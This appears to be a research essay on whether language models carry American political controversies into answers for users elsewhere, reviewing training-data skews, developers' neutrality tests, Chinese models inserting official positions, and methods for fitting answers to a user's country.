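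Harsher scoring of Mandarin answers could explain some of the gap between the languages, but probably not all of it, since Qwen's rate hardly changed. The diverted answers also repeated recognisable slogans, such as "community with a shared future for mankind", which a model would be unlikely to bring into an answer about Estonia by chance. The experiment is good evidence that some Chinese models, as served to these users, put official Chinese positions into answers about other countries, though the exact percentages are much less reliable.

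How often the models diverted depended more on the subject of the question than on the country. Diversions were about as common for China's partners as for its rivals, as one would expect if the models applied a fixed list of sensitive subjects everywhere. Taiwan was the exception, because Qwen seldom diverted elsewhere but did so in 97.5% of its answers about Taiwan. Its answer to a question about Taiwan's cuisine opened with the statement that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China.

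CEIAS attributes the spillover to Chinese regulation. Before launching a service to the public, a provider must show that its model responds acceptably to at least 90% of 2,000 test questions, either by refusing or by staying within approved limits. A developer might meet that requirement by training a model to react to words such as "opposition" or "censorship", whichever country they refer to. The experiment can't confirm this. The rules can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen and GLM come from companies under the same rules but diverted far less often than Kimi in English.

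Official sensitivity also differs from public disagreement. The Chinese government may treat a subject as closed whether or not Chinese people disagree about it, and the experiment did not measure public opinion in China or the other countries. It varied the country in the question but left the user's own country unstated. None of these studies ran a comparable experiment on American models, which would ask them the same questions about many countries and count the answers that brought in American parties, court rulings or arguments unprompted.

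## How training text, raters and issue lists could carry American divisions into a model

A model could pick up American divisions from the text it first learns from, from the examples and ratings that later shape its answers, or from the tests its developer uses to judge whether it is neutral. Researchers have documented a skew toward the United States at each of these stages. But no published experiment appears to have traced a political division from training data to a model's answers about another country, so the evidence covers separate steps in that process and the rest is inferred.

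### How much of the text is English, and how much is American

Web pages supply most of the text used in pretraining, much of it from a public archive called Common Crawl. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that 42% of the content in a late-2025 edition of the archive was in English and 6.5% was in Russian, the next most common language. Across the web as a whole, W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, almost the same as a year earlier.

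Developers filter this text and choose their own mixture, which can greatly raise the English share. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, collect the published figures, which are about 93% English for GPT-3 and about 90% for Llama 2 and Claude 2. All three models date from 2023 or earlier, and there seem to be no comparable figures for today's leading models.

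*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that FineWeb, an openly available pretraining collection, contains over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, and that its companion for other languages contains over 3 trillion words. At a typical rate of three-quarters of a word per token, English makes up nearly four-fifths of the two combined.

The American share is harder to establish. By one estimate, servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the content in C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl, with India next at 3.4%. But hosting is a poor guide to who wrote something, since a Swedish newspaper can rent an American server. Web addresses help only a little, because Common Crawl can assign an address to a region if it ends in a country code, but not if it ends in .com or .net.

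Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and counted how often each appeared in six pretraining collections. American spellings averaged between 73% and 87% of the uses, and American vocabulary between 61% and 75%. British forms are standard in India, Nigeria and Australia, so much of the English-speaking world shares the remainder. But many people outside the United States write American English, and some British publishers prefer "-ize" to "-ise". The figures measure only spelling and vocabulary, so the American share of political argument could be higher or lower.

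### When American arguments outnumber local ones

Suppose a model's training text includes 1,000 documents about whether abortion should be legal (the numbers are invented). Americans wrote 700 of them and disagree with one another. Swedes wrote 20, and nearly all of those take legal abortion for granted. A model that ignores which country an argument comes from will learn that people disagree about legal abortion. Even a model that tracks the country has only 20 documents to learn from that Sweden is different.

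The imbalance may be worse for settled questions, because people seldom write to defend something that nobody around them disputes. A question that Swedes agree on and Americans dispute would then come up less often in Swedish text than in American text, even if people in both countries wrote the same amount about politics overall.

The closest test of whether text has this sort of influence is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sampled English documents from the training data of three open models and used other language models to label them. On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right. Common topics on both sides included the workings of the federal government. Right-leaning texts also focused on gun laws and legal issues around abortion, and left-leaning ones on local subjects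 such as agriculture in California. The researchers didn't count documents by country, but many of these topics are recognisably American.

They then compared the documents' positions on eight policy areas with the models' own answers. For each area, they scored the documents as

(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

The score is 0 when the two sides are equally common. Across seven pairings of a model with its training data, the average correlation between the documents' scores and the model's positions was 0.88. On law and order, most of the collections were close to balanced, and most of the models had no strong position. That is roughly what we would expect if models take no strong position on a question when their training text is divided over it.

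These correlations are only suggestive, because each rests on just eight policy areas and the researchers didn't test whether changing the training text changes the models' answers. A model with no consistent position may also be contradicting itself from one answer to the next rather than presenting a question as two-sided.

More local text wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* describes a dataset of 118 million state media articles taken from the FineWeb collections. If a government outlet presents a disputed policy as the will of the whole nation, a model trained on its articles could miss the controversy.

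### What carries over from English to other languages

A Pole who asks a question in Polish may still get an answer shaped by English text, because a multilingual model uses largely the same parameters for every language. Weeber and colleagues (2026), cited by Ceron and colleagues, found that steering a model's political leaning in one language also affected its political opinions in others. This is direct evidence that opinions transfer between languages, but it doesn't show that judgments about which topics are controversial transfer too.

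The transfer between languages is incomplete. Lim and Röttger found that the same models were neutral less often in Chinese than in English on the same issues, so some of the models' behavior is specific to each language. No one yet knows how much of an English-language controversy carries over into Polish or Swahili.

### When nobody names the country

People often don't mention their country when they ask a question, because it seems obvious to them. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, tested what models assume when this happens. They wrote 44 factual questions whose answers differ from place to place, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age, and put them to 32 models in 12 languages. The language of the question was the only clue to where the person was.

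Their measure of American bias, calculated for the 11 languages other than English, is

share of responses that include the American answer − share expected from local answers that happen to match it

The second term matters because the local answer is sometimes the same as the American one. The drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, for example, so a model that answers 21 in Indonesian may be correct. On average, local answers matched the American one 26% of the time, but the models gave the American answer 50% of the time, a bias of 24 percentage points. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

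The American answer could appear in several ways, with different implications.

| How the American answer appeared | Example | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Added to a correct local answer | Asked in Korean for an international phone code, a model listed Korea, the US and Japan | 17.5% |
| Chosen from several valid local answers | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model gave 911, which is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain | 8.7% |
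| In place of any local answer | Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, a model gave 17 September 1787 | 6.5% |
| Only as a comparison | Asked in Spanish about verb forms, a model contrasted Spanish with English | 1.4% |

A model does little harm by adding the United States to a list if it labels the American entry. The closest parallel to false controversy is replacing the local answer with an American one, as when a Swede asks whether abortion is controversial and gets an account of the American dispute. Such replacement was much less common than the headline figure of 50% suggests. The measure also rises when a model lists more countries, since any long list is likely to include the United States.

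Naming the country helped, but models still gave some American answers. Among models more than 70% accurate when told the country, the American answer made up a larger share of the more accurate models' errors. The questions about government and infrastructure, the nearest to politics, were among those with the strongest American default. But all 44 questions were about facts, and Mor-Lan and colleagues say they did not evaluate values or moral norms.

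One explanation for this default is that a model learns competing facts without learning where each one applies. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested this by training models from scratch on news articles from four continents. They put each article's web address, country and continent above the text for some models and left this information out for others. The amount of text, model design and training procedure were the same, so any difference in performance should come from the location data.

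The test used 1,700 multiple-choice questions, such as which agency releases census numbers. The researchers asked each question twice, naming a different country each time. A model succeeded if its preference shifted to the right answer for each country.

| Model size | Trained without location data | Trained with location data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% | 1.7 points |
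| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% | 2.8 points |

Adding location data helped only a little, and even the best model failed to switch answers on about three-quarters of the questions. Increasing model size from 1 to 3 billion parameters helped far more, so missing location labels can explain only part of the failure, at least in models this small.

The experiment tests whether the models can match an answer to a country, a skill they would need to avoid applying American divisions elsewhere, so it doesn't show that their default was American. The larger model improved by 8.4 points on a separate test of opinions in different countries, which hints that the benefit extends beyond facts, but the model did not improve significantly on another test based on values surveys.

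When Mukherjee and colleagues left out all the text from one continent, location data couldn't make up for it. A "Sweden" label helps a model organise the Swedish text it has seen, but it can't supply arguments missing from that text. The researchers trained each version only once, used only news, and worked with models far smaller than current commercial ones, so the exact gains may not carry over.

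### Text from different years

A country's political disagreements also change over time, and pretraining usually mixes text from many years. FineWeb's English part comes from crawls between mid-2013 and mid-2025, and a page may be much older than the crawl that collected it. A model trained on such a mixture can learn that people argue about an issue without learning when the argument began or whether it is over.

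Suppose a country agrees about a question for ten years and then divides over it for two. If people publish 100 articles a year on it throughout, only 200 of the 1,200 articles (17%) come from the period of dispute, and a model could easily describe the question as settled. But disputes attract attention, and if people publish ten times as much once the dispute starts, 2,000 of the 3,000 articles (67%) come from those two years. The model might then describe the country as having always been divided, or keep describing it as divided after people agree again.

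A model's information about public opinion could go out of date quickly. Canadian opinion on gender-affirming care for teenagers went from majority support in 2023 to a near-even split in 2026. Training text collected through 2025 would mostly come from before that split.

The problem may be worse outside English. FineWeb's collection for other languages stops in mid-2024, a year before the English one. A dispute that broke out in Poland in late 2024 would be missing from the Polish text, and the model's only information about it would come from English text.

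Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that adding publication dates to training text could help a model tell periods apart, but they have not tested this. Web search is another remedy. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two of its Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of test questions about the 2026 American midterm elections. Questions about who is standing in an election obviously require current information, but the need to check whether Canadians still agree about something is less obvious, so a model may not search.

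### Who writes and rates the examples

Post-training often reflects North American norms and can push a model further towards an American view of the world, according to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work*.

The most systematic evidence again concerns spelling and vocabulary. Nayeem and Rafiei examined 21 public post-training datasets and found that American forms were more common than British ones in all of them. The American share was 76% overall and 81% in the datasets that record preferences or judgements about safety. These figures don't show which topics the writers and raters consider controversial, or where they live, since a contractor in Nairobi may be following an American style guide.

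Sometimes the rater is a model. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the written principles for Claude into 329 criteria and had each model they were training score and rank candidate answers. A model that already treats abortion as contested everywhere could reward answers that do the same and so reinforce its own assumption, though the study did not look for this.

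Two comparisons of models before and after post-training suggest that post-training can strengthen an American default. Mor-Lan and colleagues found more American answers after post-training in every family of models they compared. The models also listed more answers per question, and the two increases were almost perfectly correlated (0.95). Longer lists therefore probably account for much of the change, but the extra example was repeatedly the United States. Moore and colleagues found that Llama 3's sharp contrast between euthanasia and women's rights appeared only after post-training. Ziaei found a different effect, that post-training makes simulated populations more uniform, which could hide a real division instead of importing one.

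Models' political leanings seem to form before post-training. In the one model family for which Ceron and colleagues had data from every stage, post-training mostly strengthened leanings the model already had. A developer who changed only the raters might therefore leave much of the effect of pretraining in place.

### Rules that name contested topics

Developers can also tell a model directly which topics are controversial. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the character traits that Anthropic has used in training since early 2024. One trait is to inform the user or set out different views on controversial subjects without taking sides, and its examples include abortion rights, gun control and immigration.

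This is the clearest documented case of a developer training a model to treat particular topics as contested. Abortion and gun control are also the two issues that Americans in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey often named and Britons rarely did. If Claude applied the trait the same way everywhere, it would treat abortion as controversial even when talking to a Swede.

Anthropic says that it trains Claude to engage with political topics around the world and that it regularly revises the traits it trains Claude to have. It also says it wants Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. That wording lists no topics and could lead to different answers in different countries, but it doesn't specify whose consensus counts.

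Claude Opus 4's refusals in *MillStone* are consistent with the list. When asked to choose a side, it refused 38% of the time on legalising abortion, 69% on sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement) and 83% on gun control. All three fall under topics named in the trait. It refused far less often when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones. The questions were in English and about American controversies, so the results don't show how Claude would have answered a Swede. Other parts of its training could also have caused the refusals.

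Training a model on a short list of topics can affect how it treats topics that aren't on the list. Gaebler and colleagues used 2,000 questions on 25 American political topics and rewarded either liberal or conservative arguments. The models' political leaning shifted both on the topics they were trained on and on topics the researchers had held back. This makes it plausible that a habit learned from American issues would spread to issues elsewhere, although all the topics were American and the researchers changed which side the models favoured, not whether they saw two sides.

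Rewarding a model for balance could also carry American divisions into it. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, had a model write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each of a set of topics, and gave the highest reward to answers midway between the two. Training on about 1,000 prompts was enough to raise a small model's score for treating the two sides alike from 21% to 62%. If the left-leaning and right-leaning answers reflect American politics, so does the midpoint. A Swede could consider an answer on abortion halfway between American liberals and conservatives to be a fringe view in Sweden.

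### Which issues the tests include

Developers' own tests could reinforce American divisions in a model, because a company tends to improve what it measures. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that its test is meant both to evaluate and to train the company's models. The table compares the issue lists in several tests.

| Test | Size | Source of the issues |
|---|---|---|
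| OpenAI, October 2025 | About 500 prompts on 100 topics | American party platforms and "culturally salient issues" |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics | Mainly current American political debate |
| *MillStone*, 2025 | 107 issues | Debates in the United States, from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website |
| Phan and colleagues, May 2026 | Matched pairs of topics | Opposing sides, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights |
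| Gaebler and colleagues, September 2026 | 2,000 questions on 25 topics | American politics |

Some of these issues matter elsewhere too, as immigration does in Britain, but a list drawn from American politics can easily leave out the issues that divide Iraqis.

Anthropic tests whether a model helps equally with paired requests from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, which is good evidence that it treats both sides equally on American issues. The company also reports how often answers acknowledge an opposing view. A high figure may be desirable on a question that divides the user's country, but if the question is settled there, it could mean the model is presenting a false controversy.

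Anthropic acknowledges that it focused mainly on American debate, did not assess international contexts and did not anticipate how debates might change. It also suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by public opinion or salience, which would bring it closer to the surveys. Its April 2026 update reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, but no results for international politics.

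OpenAI began its work on bias with American English. It says early results show that the main "axes" of bias are consistent across regions, and it takes this as a sign that its framework works globally. The five axes are dismissing the user's view, escalating the user's political language, expressing personal opinions, covering one side more than another, and refusing without a good reason.

These axes describe how an answer can be biased, but not which questions a test should ask or whether a question has two substantial sides in a given country. Suppose a chatbot calmly tells a Swedish user that Sweden is split over abortion and gives both sides equal space. It would do well on all five axes, because it expressed no opinion, insulted nobody and refused nothing, yet it would be presenting a false controversy. A chatbot that told an Indian user that nobody objects to contraception could lose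 marks for one-sided coverage, but only if the test included contraception and the grader knew that Indians disagree about it.

The axes could therefore work in every region even if the topic list worked only in the United States. OpenAI gives no regional figures with its claim and does not appear to have published a later version with topics from other countries. It also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias. That estimate uses the same grading method, so it provides little evidence of how often ChatGPT presents a settled question as open.

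Newer tests address parts of the problem. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) replace about 500 of the 3,135 prompts in *NewsBench* every month, which should help the test keep up with changing disputes. They also object to using opinion polls as a standard for the quality of news answers. That objection is fair when the question is whether a claim is true or a source is reliable, but a good poll is the right evidence for whether a country's people disagree.

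Translating a test into another language does not make it cover local issues. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) used the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, in 14 languages, but acknowledges that the quiz was designed mainly for Western politics. It recommends that future work vary country and language separately. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) covers more than 50 countries and over 30 languages, but examines how models respond when the same political content appears in different languages. This can reveal differences between languages, but not which subjects people in each country argue about.

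*Framing the Narrative* (2026) goes further and adapts its list of ten contentious topics to the United States, Britain and Australia, testing gun control only in the United States. But it compares the countries only on the topics that all three share. This makes the comparison fairer for the paper's purpose, but it leaves out the issues that could best show whether a model applies one country's divisions to another.

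Some countries already have local lists of issues on voting advice websites, which ask people about current policies before elections and match their answers with the parties' positions. Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from such websites in seven European countries. A researcher could use each country's own statements and add survey data on how far its people disagree about them. Because the statements are written to tell parties apart, they would still tend to miss questions on which the parties agree but the public is split in half, like the one in the invented country B.

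## Attempts to fit a model's answers to the user's country

Researchers have tried to bring models' answers closer to opinion in a particular country by naming the country, asking in its language, supplying local survey results, or training the model on survey data. Nearly all these experiments score the models' answers to survey questions. None tests whether a chatbot stops telling Swedes that abortion divides their country, so the experiments show only whether a method might reduce a model's mistakes about which issues are controversial in a country.

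### Naming the country

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions in the languages of 13 countries. They asked each question on its own and with one of three additions, along the lines of "I am from Kenya", "Answer as if you are from Kenya" or "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?"

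The study measured how far each answer was from local people's answers, and compared that with the distance for the model's ordinary answer in English. The table shows how much of the original distance each prompt removed, calculated from the study's averages. A negative figure means the answers moved further away.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
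| Local language only | −1% | −3% | 3% | −11% |
| "I am from Kenya" | 2% | 6% | 10% | −2% |
| "Answer as if you are from Kenya" | 9% | 6% | 16% | 6% |
| "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?" | 21% | 6% | 20% | 11% |

Three of the four models did best when asked for a forecast, so they have some information about countries that they don't use when a user merely mentions where they live. It isn't obvious that they should adopt local opinions, since someone who says "I am from Kenya" hasn't asked for the average Kenyan's view. But a chatbot could use the forecast to decide whether to describe a question as contested in Kenya.

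Naming the country improved answers most on religion and least on trust in institutions and democracy. GPT-5.4, for example, greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and missed the high trust that Chinese respondents reported. Iraq and many other countries are unusually divided over institutional trust and democracy, so naming the country may help least where an American list of issues is already least useful.

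The experiment also can't show whether naming a country helps a model judge how divided that country is, because the model gave only one answer per question. In the invented country B, half the people answer 2 and half answer 4, so any answer from 2 to 4 is on average a quarter of the scale away from people's answers. A model would get the same score for answering 3, which nobody chose, as for answering 2 or 4.

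Two studies suggest that the effect of naming a country also depends on the prompt's language and the questionnaire. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that naming a country reduced models' total distance from American and Chinese survey values by 18.7% with English prompts, but by only 4.9% with Chinese ones. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), giving a model a national persona worked better for the model's own country on one questionnaire and for the other country on another.

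### Asking in the local language

In the table above, switching to the local language without naming a country moved the answers of three of the four models further from those of the people who speak it. Language seems to help more when the prompt also names the country. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight open models on 27 countries, using Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. Accuracy generally rose, but it fell for some pairings of model and language, including the Llama 3 models in Arabic.

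Their most striking example is a question that asks people to choose between freedom and security. In the survey, 70% of Americans chose freedom and 90% of Jordanians chose security. When asked in English to answer as a Jordanian, Qwen2.5-72B put a 100% probability on freedom. When asked in Arabic, it put 79% on security. The Arabic answer is much closer to the survey result, although it still makes Jordanians look more divided than they were in the survey. The researchers picked this case to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how often a change of language helps this much.

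Eriksson and colleagues also repeated part of their everyday-norms study in local languages, covering 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The four models had understated the differences between societies, and using local languages closed 22% to 69% of that gap. To check whether the models assigned the added differences to the right societies, the researchers asked about each of four societies in each of four languages. The added differences improved the match with the survey in two models but not in the other two.

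A model built for a particular language isn't necessarily better at this either. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais, a small model built for Arabic, on Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. Asking it for a forecast moved its answers slightly further from people's answers, while the answers of all four larger general models moved closer.

### Supplying local survey results

Without help, the models that Jian and colleagues tested often described countries such as Iraq poorly. More than 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans, but GLM-4-9B, the most accurate of the nine models, predicted about 40% for both. On more than half of all questions, GLM-4-9B's predictions for Iraqis were closer to Americans' actual answers than to Iraqis'.

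The researchers describe this as a pull towards the United States, but an unsure model could produce the same result. If it spreads its predictions over all the possible answers, they will look more like the answers of a country with mixed opinions than those of a country that nearly agrees. Either way, the model makes a near-unanimous public look divided, which counts as false controversy when measured by dispersion.

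They then used the prompt to tell each model how a group, such as Iraqi women aged 25 to 44, had answered three related questions, and asked how that group would answer another. Accuracy rose for almost every model, and the scores became more even across the 59 countries. For GLM-4-9B, the variation in accuracy between countries, relative to average accuracy, fell by nearly half.

Choosing the three questions by a simple search for shared words worked well, but some of the benefit disappeared when the models first expanded the question in their own words and searched with the expanded version. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, had predicted that Mexicans would mostly trust foreigners "somewhat". Word search moved its prediction towards Mexicans' real answers, but searching with the model's own expansion moved it back. The researchers suggest that a model searching on its own assumptions tends to find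 material that confirms them.

This is the most promising of the prompting methods, but the extra information in the test came from the same people in the same survey. A real chatbot would often have only an old poll or a news report. The models tested were also small or old by current standards. If a good local poll on the exact question exists, a chatbot can look it up and report the result.

### Training on survey answers

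In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven open models to predict what share of a country's people would choose each answer to a survey question. The training data covered 150 questions in 46 countries. They then tested the models on new questions and on other countries, including eight in Africa.

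Training adjusted each model to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares people's shares, p, with the model's predicted shares, q:

Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

If a country splits 50–50 on a question, a prediction of 60–40 has a divergence of 0.02 (using natural logarithms), while a prediction of 90–10 has a divergence of 0.51. Training a model this way therefore penalizes it heavily for treating a split public as united.

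For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average similarity between predicted and real answers rose from 0.61 to 0.82, where 1 means they are identical. Similarity was higher for familiar questions in new countries (0.88 to 0.89) than for new questions (about 0.78).

When the researchers replaced the country's name with that of a random country, the trained model still scored 0.79, so most of its gain came from learning how people in general answer surveys. Across the seven models, this general learning accounted for between about half and nine-tenths of the gain. The trained models' predictions still differed less between countries than people's answers do.

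The effect of training depends heavily on its target. Ziaei trained Tulu 3 70B on survey data to match individual respondents' answers, which raised the share it got right by eight percentage points but cut its dispersion retention from 0.64 to 0.50. Making its choice of answers more random raised retention only to 0.51. Mixing in answers from a model without this kind of training raised retention to 0.62, but to only 0.36 for Nigeria.

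Rewarding a model for matching the distribution of answers doesn't always work. When Ziaei tried this with a smaller model and a different training method, retention fell from 0.73 to 0.21. Cao and colleagues had their models state the share of each answer for a whole country, whereas Ziaei's model still had to give one answer for each person, and this difference probably matters.

| Method | Average answers | Spread within a country | Differences between countries |
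|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the country | Usually a little closer | Not tested | Still too small |
| Local language | Mixed | Not tested separately | Larger, but not always more accurate |
| Local survey results | Whole distribution closer | Not tested separately | Accuracy more even across countries |
| Training on individual answers | Closer | Smaller, so worse | Not tested separately |
| Training on shares | Whole distribution closer | Not tested separately | Still too small |

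"Whole distribution closer" means that the average, the spread or both improved, because the score combines the two. Only Ziaei measured spread separately, and it got worse.

Cao and colleagues' models only predict survey results, and the study doesn't show that training would change how a general chatbot answers users. Training on more local text has had only small effects so far. Jian and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 with and without extra training in six languages. The version with extra Arabic training was 3.4% more accurate for Morocco than the one without it, but 1.2% less accurate for Jordan.

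### An answer that both sides approve of

A model that predicts opinion perfectly still needs a rule for answering people who disagree. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that a neutral answer to a controversial question is one that opposing sides approve of equally and as much as possible.

An answer can be chosen in two steps, using each side's average approval of the possible answers. The first step removes any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The second picks, from those left, the answer with the smallest difference between the two averages. Without the first step, the chosen answer could be one that both sides dislike equally, as they might if a model refused to reply.

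The researchers tested this on 20 American issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They took 10 questions about each issue from Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan, and collected eight answers to each question. Five were ordinary answers, each from a different model. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, two taking opposite sides of the issue and one with a paragraph for each side. The 7,434 American participants stated their own positions on four issues, read one answer about each and rated it on seven statements, giving 208,152 ratings in total.

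The table shows average agreement with "I approve of this AI response", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
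| Grok 4.1, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People who disagreed about an issue could therefore approve of the same answer, and they approved of it almost as much as one that took their side. Grok's answers got almost equal approval, but both sides preferred the two-paragraph answer, which was the most neutral on 12 of the 20 issues.

The averages don't show that some participants resisted the two-paragraph answer. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for this answer than for one that took their side. Some people objected to any mention of the other side, including one who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

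The definition groups people by their position on the issue itself, so it doesn't need a left-right axis. This makes it better suited to Austria, where social conservatives tend to be on the economic left, and to Iraq, where people divide over elites. Even in the United States, views on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to being liberal or conservative.

### What the test would need in another country

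No one appears to have run this test outside the United States, though Stray and colleagues hope someone will. A researcher would first have to use local surveys or parliamentary votes to find out which issues divide the country. They would then need a question that captures each disagreement, realistic requests in the local language, and enough people from each side to rate the answers.

Deciding what counts as a side is the hardest step. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that picks k positions to represent a population of n people, and guarantees representation to any like-minded group of at least n/k people. With two positions, a group must make up half the population to be guaranteed a place. About 5% of Swedes oppose legal abortion, so their view is guaranteed a place only if k is at least 20. The choice of k therefore largely decides whether abortion counts as contested in Sweden.

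If a researcher copied the American design and treated Swedish supporters and opponents as two equal sides, the 5% would have as much influence on the answer as everyone else, which could well create a false controversy. Stray and colleagues mention that approval could instead be proportional to each side's size, but they didn't test this.

Small minorities are also hard to measure. The American study had about 1,500 participants rating 80 answers on each issue. In a Swedish study of the same size, only about 75 participants would oppose legal abortion, or fewer than one opponent for each of the 80 answers.

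### Three hard cases for local fit

Even if a model could fit its answers to a country perfectly, it isn't clear that it always should. Wedgwood and colleagues say that matching a survey doesn't make an answer morally or politically correct.

If half of a country doubts that a well-tested vaccine is safe, a model fitted to local opinion would wrongly treat its safety as an open question. Balanced approval could have the same result. If an accurate answer gets 0.9 approval from people who trust the vaccine and 0.3 from people who doubt it, while an answer claiming that experts are divided gets 0.6 from both, the definition of balanced approval would select the false answer.

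Stray and colleagues limited their study to questions about values, partly to avoid this problem. They hypothesize that people will object to misleading arguments, which would push answers towards the truth. They also argue that most factual disputes are really about which sources to trust. Distrust of a source doesn't make the evidence less clear, though it may be a good reason to explain the evidence carefully to doubters.

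Agreement may also be insincere. In Nigeria, for example, the law gives people who accept homosexuality a reason to hide that view. A model trained on Nigerian survey answers would learn the near-consensus but not the pressure behind it. Balanced approval has the same problem, because researchers could count the ratings of Nigerians who accept homosexuality only if those people revealed their view. A more honest answer would include the survey result, the law and the possibility that some people hid their views.

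Finally, some people disagree even where a country has a real consensus. If a Swede who opposes abortion asks a chatbot for the best arguments against it, a model that has learned that most Swedes support legal abortion might refuse or give a weak answer. A model should reflect a country's consensus when it describes opinion there, but it should still explain the minority's reasons fully when asked.

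Critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal groups alike preserves the existing imbalance of power. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives a small group more weight per person, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. Their reply works only for minorities large enough to count as a side.

### Which disagreements should a model describe?

A developer could have a model follow opinion in the user's country, describe disagreement both there and worldwide, or apply one standard everywhere.

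The argument for fitting answers to the user's country is that people need to understand the politics they live in. Presenting an American dispute as Swedish doesn't help a Swede do that, and an Indian should be able to learn that many Indians object to contraception. Stray and colleagues offer some support for this argument, since they would include a position because enough people hold it rather than because it seems plausible in the abstract. They add that a group shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy.

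But this policy does badly in all three hard cases. It can also give people on two sides of a border opposite answers and present each as settled, for example when Greeks and Turks ask about the Aegean islands.

Describing disagreement both within the user's country and between countries avoids that. The model could tell a Swedish user that about 95% of Swedes support legal abortion, while many other countries are divided or opposed. It could tell a Nigerian user that views rare in Nigerian surveys are common elsewhere. This fits John Stuart Mill's argument, which Stray and colleagues cite, that people should meet opposing views in their most persuasive form.

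Almost everything is contested somewhere, so a model that always mentioned worldwide disagreement would bring back false controversy in a milder form and make its answers tediously long. Giving the figures helps, because readers are unlikely to mistake "95% of Swedes" for an even split. Models can also leave out worldwide disagreement when it isn't relevant, such as when someone asks how to book an appointment. Accuracy is a harder problem, because models describe many countries poorly and would need to look up a survey instead of guessing.

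Applying one standard everywhere is more predictable and harder for a government to manipulate. It also suits people who think some questions shouldn't depend on local opinion. The researchers who measured hedging about human rights, for example, judged every answer against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Stray and colleagues consider one widely trusted source better than separate sources for hostile groups, each trusted by its own group, although they were writing about groups within a society.

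Somebody has to choose the standard, and a rule built around American controversies fits Americans best. A declaration of rights is a more widely accepted basis, but it doesn't specify how high taxes should be or show whether the Swedish public is divided.

A single standard makes most sense for facts and a few basic rights. For other questions of value, describing local opinion first, and then wider disagreement where relevant, handles the hard cases best. This is a judgement based on the arguments, because no published experiment compares the three policies with users in several countries.

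### Knowing where the user is and what people think now

These attempts all assume that the model knows which country matters, but the language of a question is only a rough guide. Wedgwood and colleagues question whether using a language implies anything about a person's values.

A user's internet address may not identify the right country either, because the user might be travelling, have emigrated, or be hiding their location. People also ask about countries they don't live in. A Swede who asks why abortion matters so much in American elections needs an account of American opinion. When the answer depends on the country and the user hasn't named one, the model can reply with a question about which country they mean, or name the country its answer describes.

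Survey data also go out of date. Wedgwood, Jian and Cao and their colleagues all used the World Values Survey wave collected between 2017 and 2022, which covered only 66 countries. A model trained on those answers would miss later changes, such as the recent split in Canada over gender-affirming care for teenagers. It might also be unable to give the user the date of its information, which a model that looks up a poll can do.
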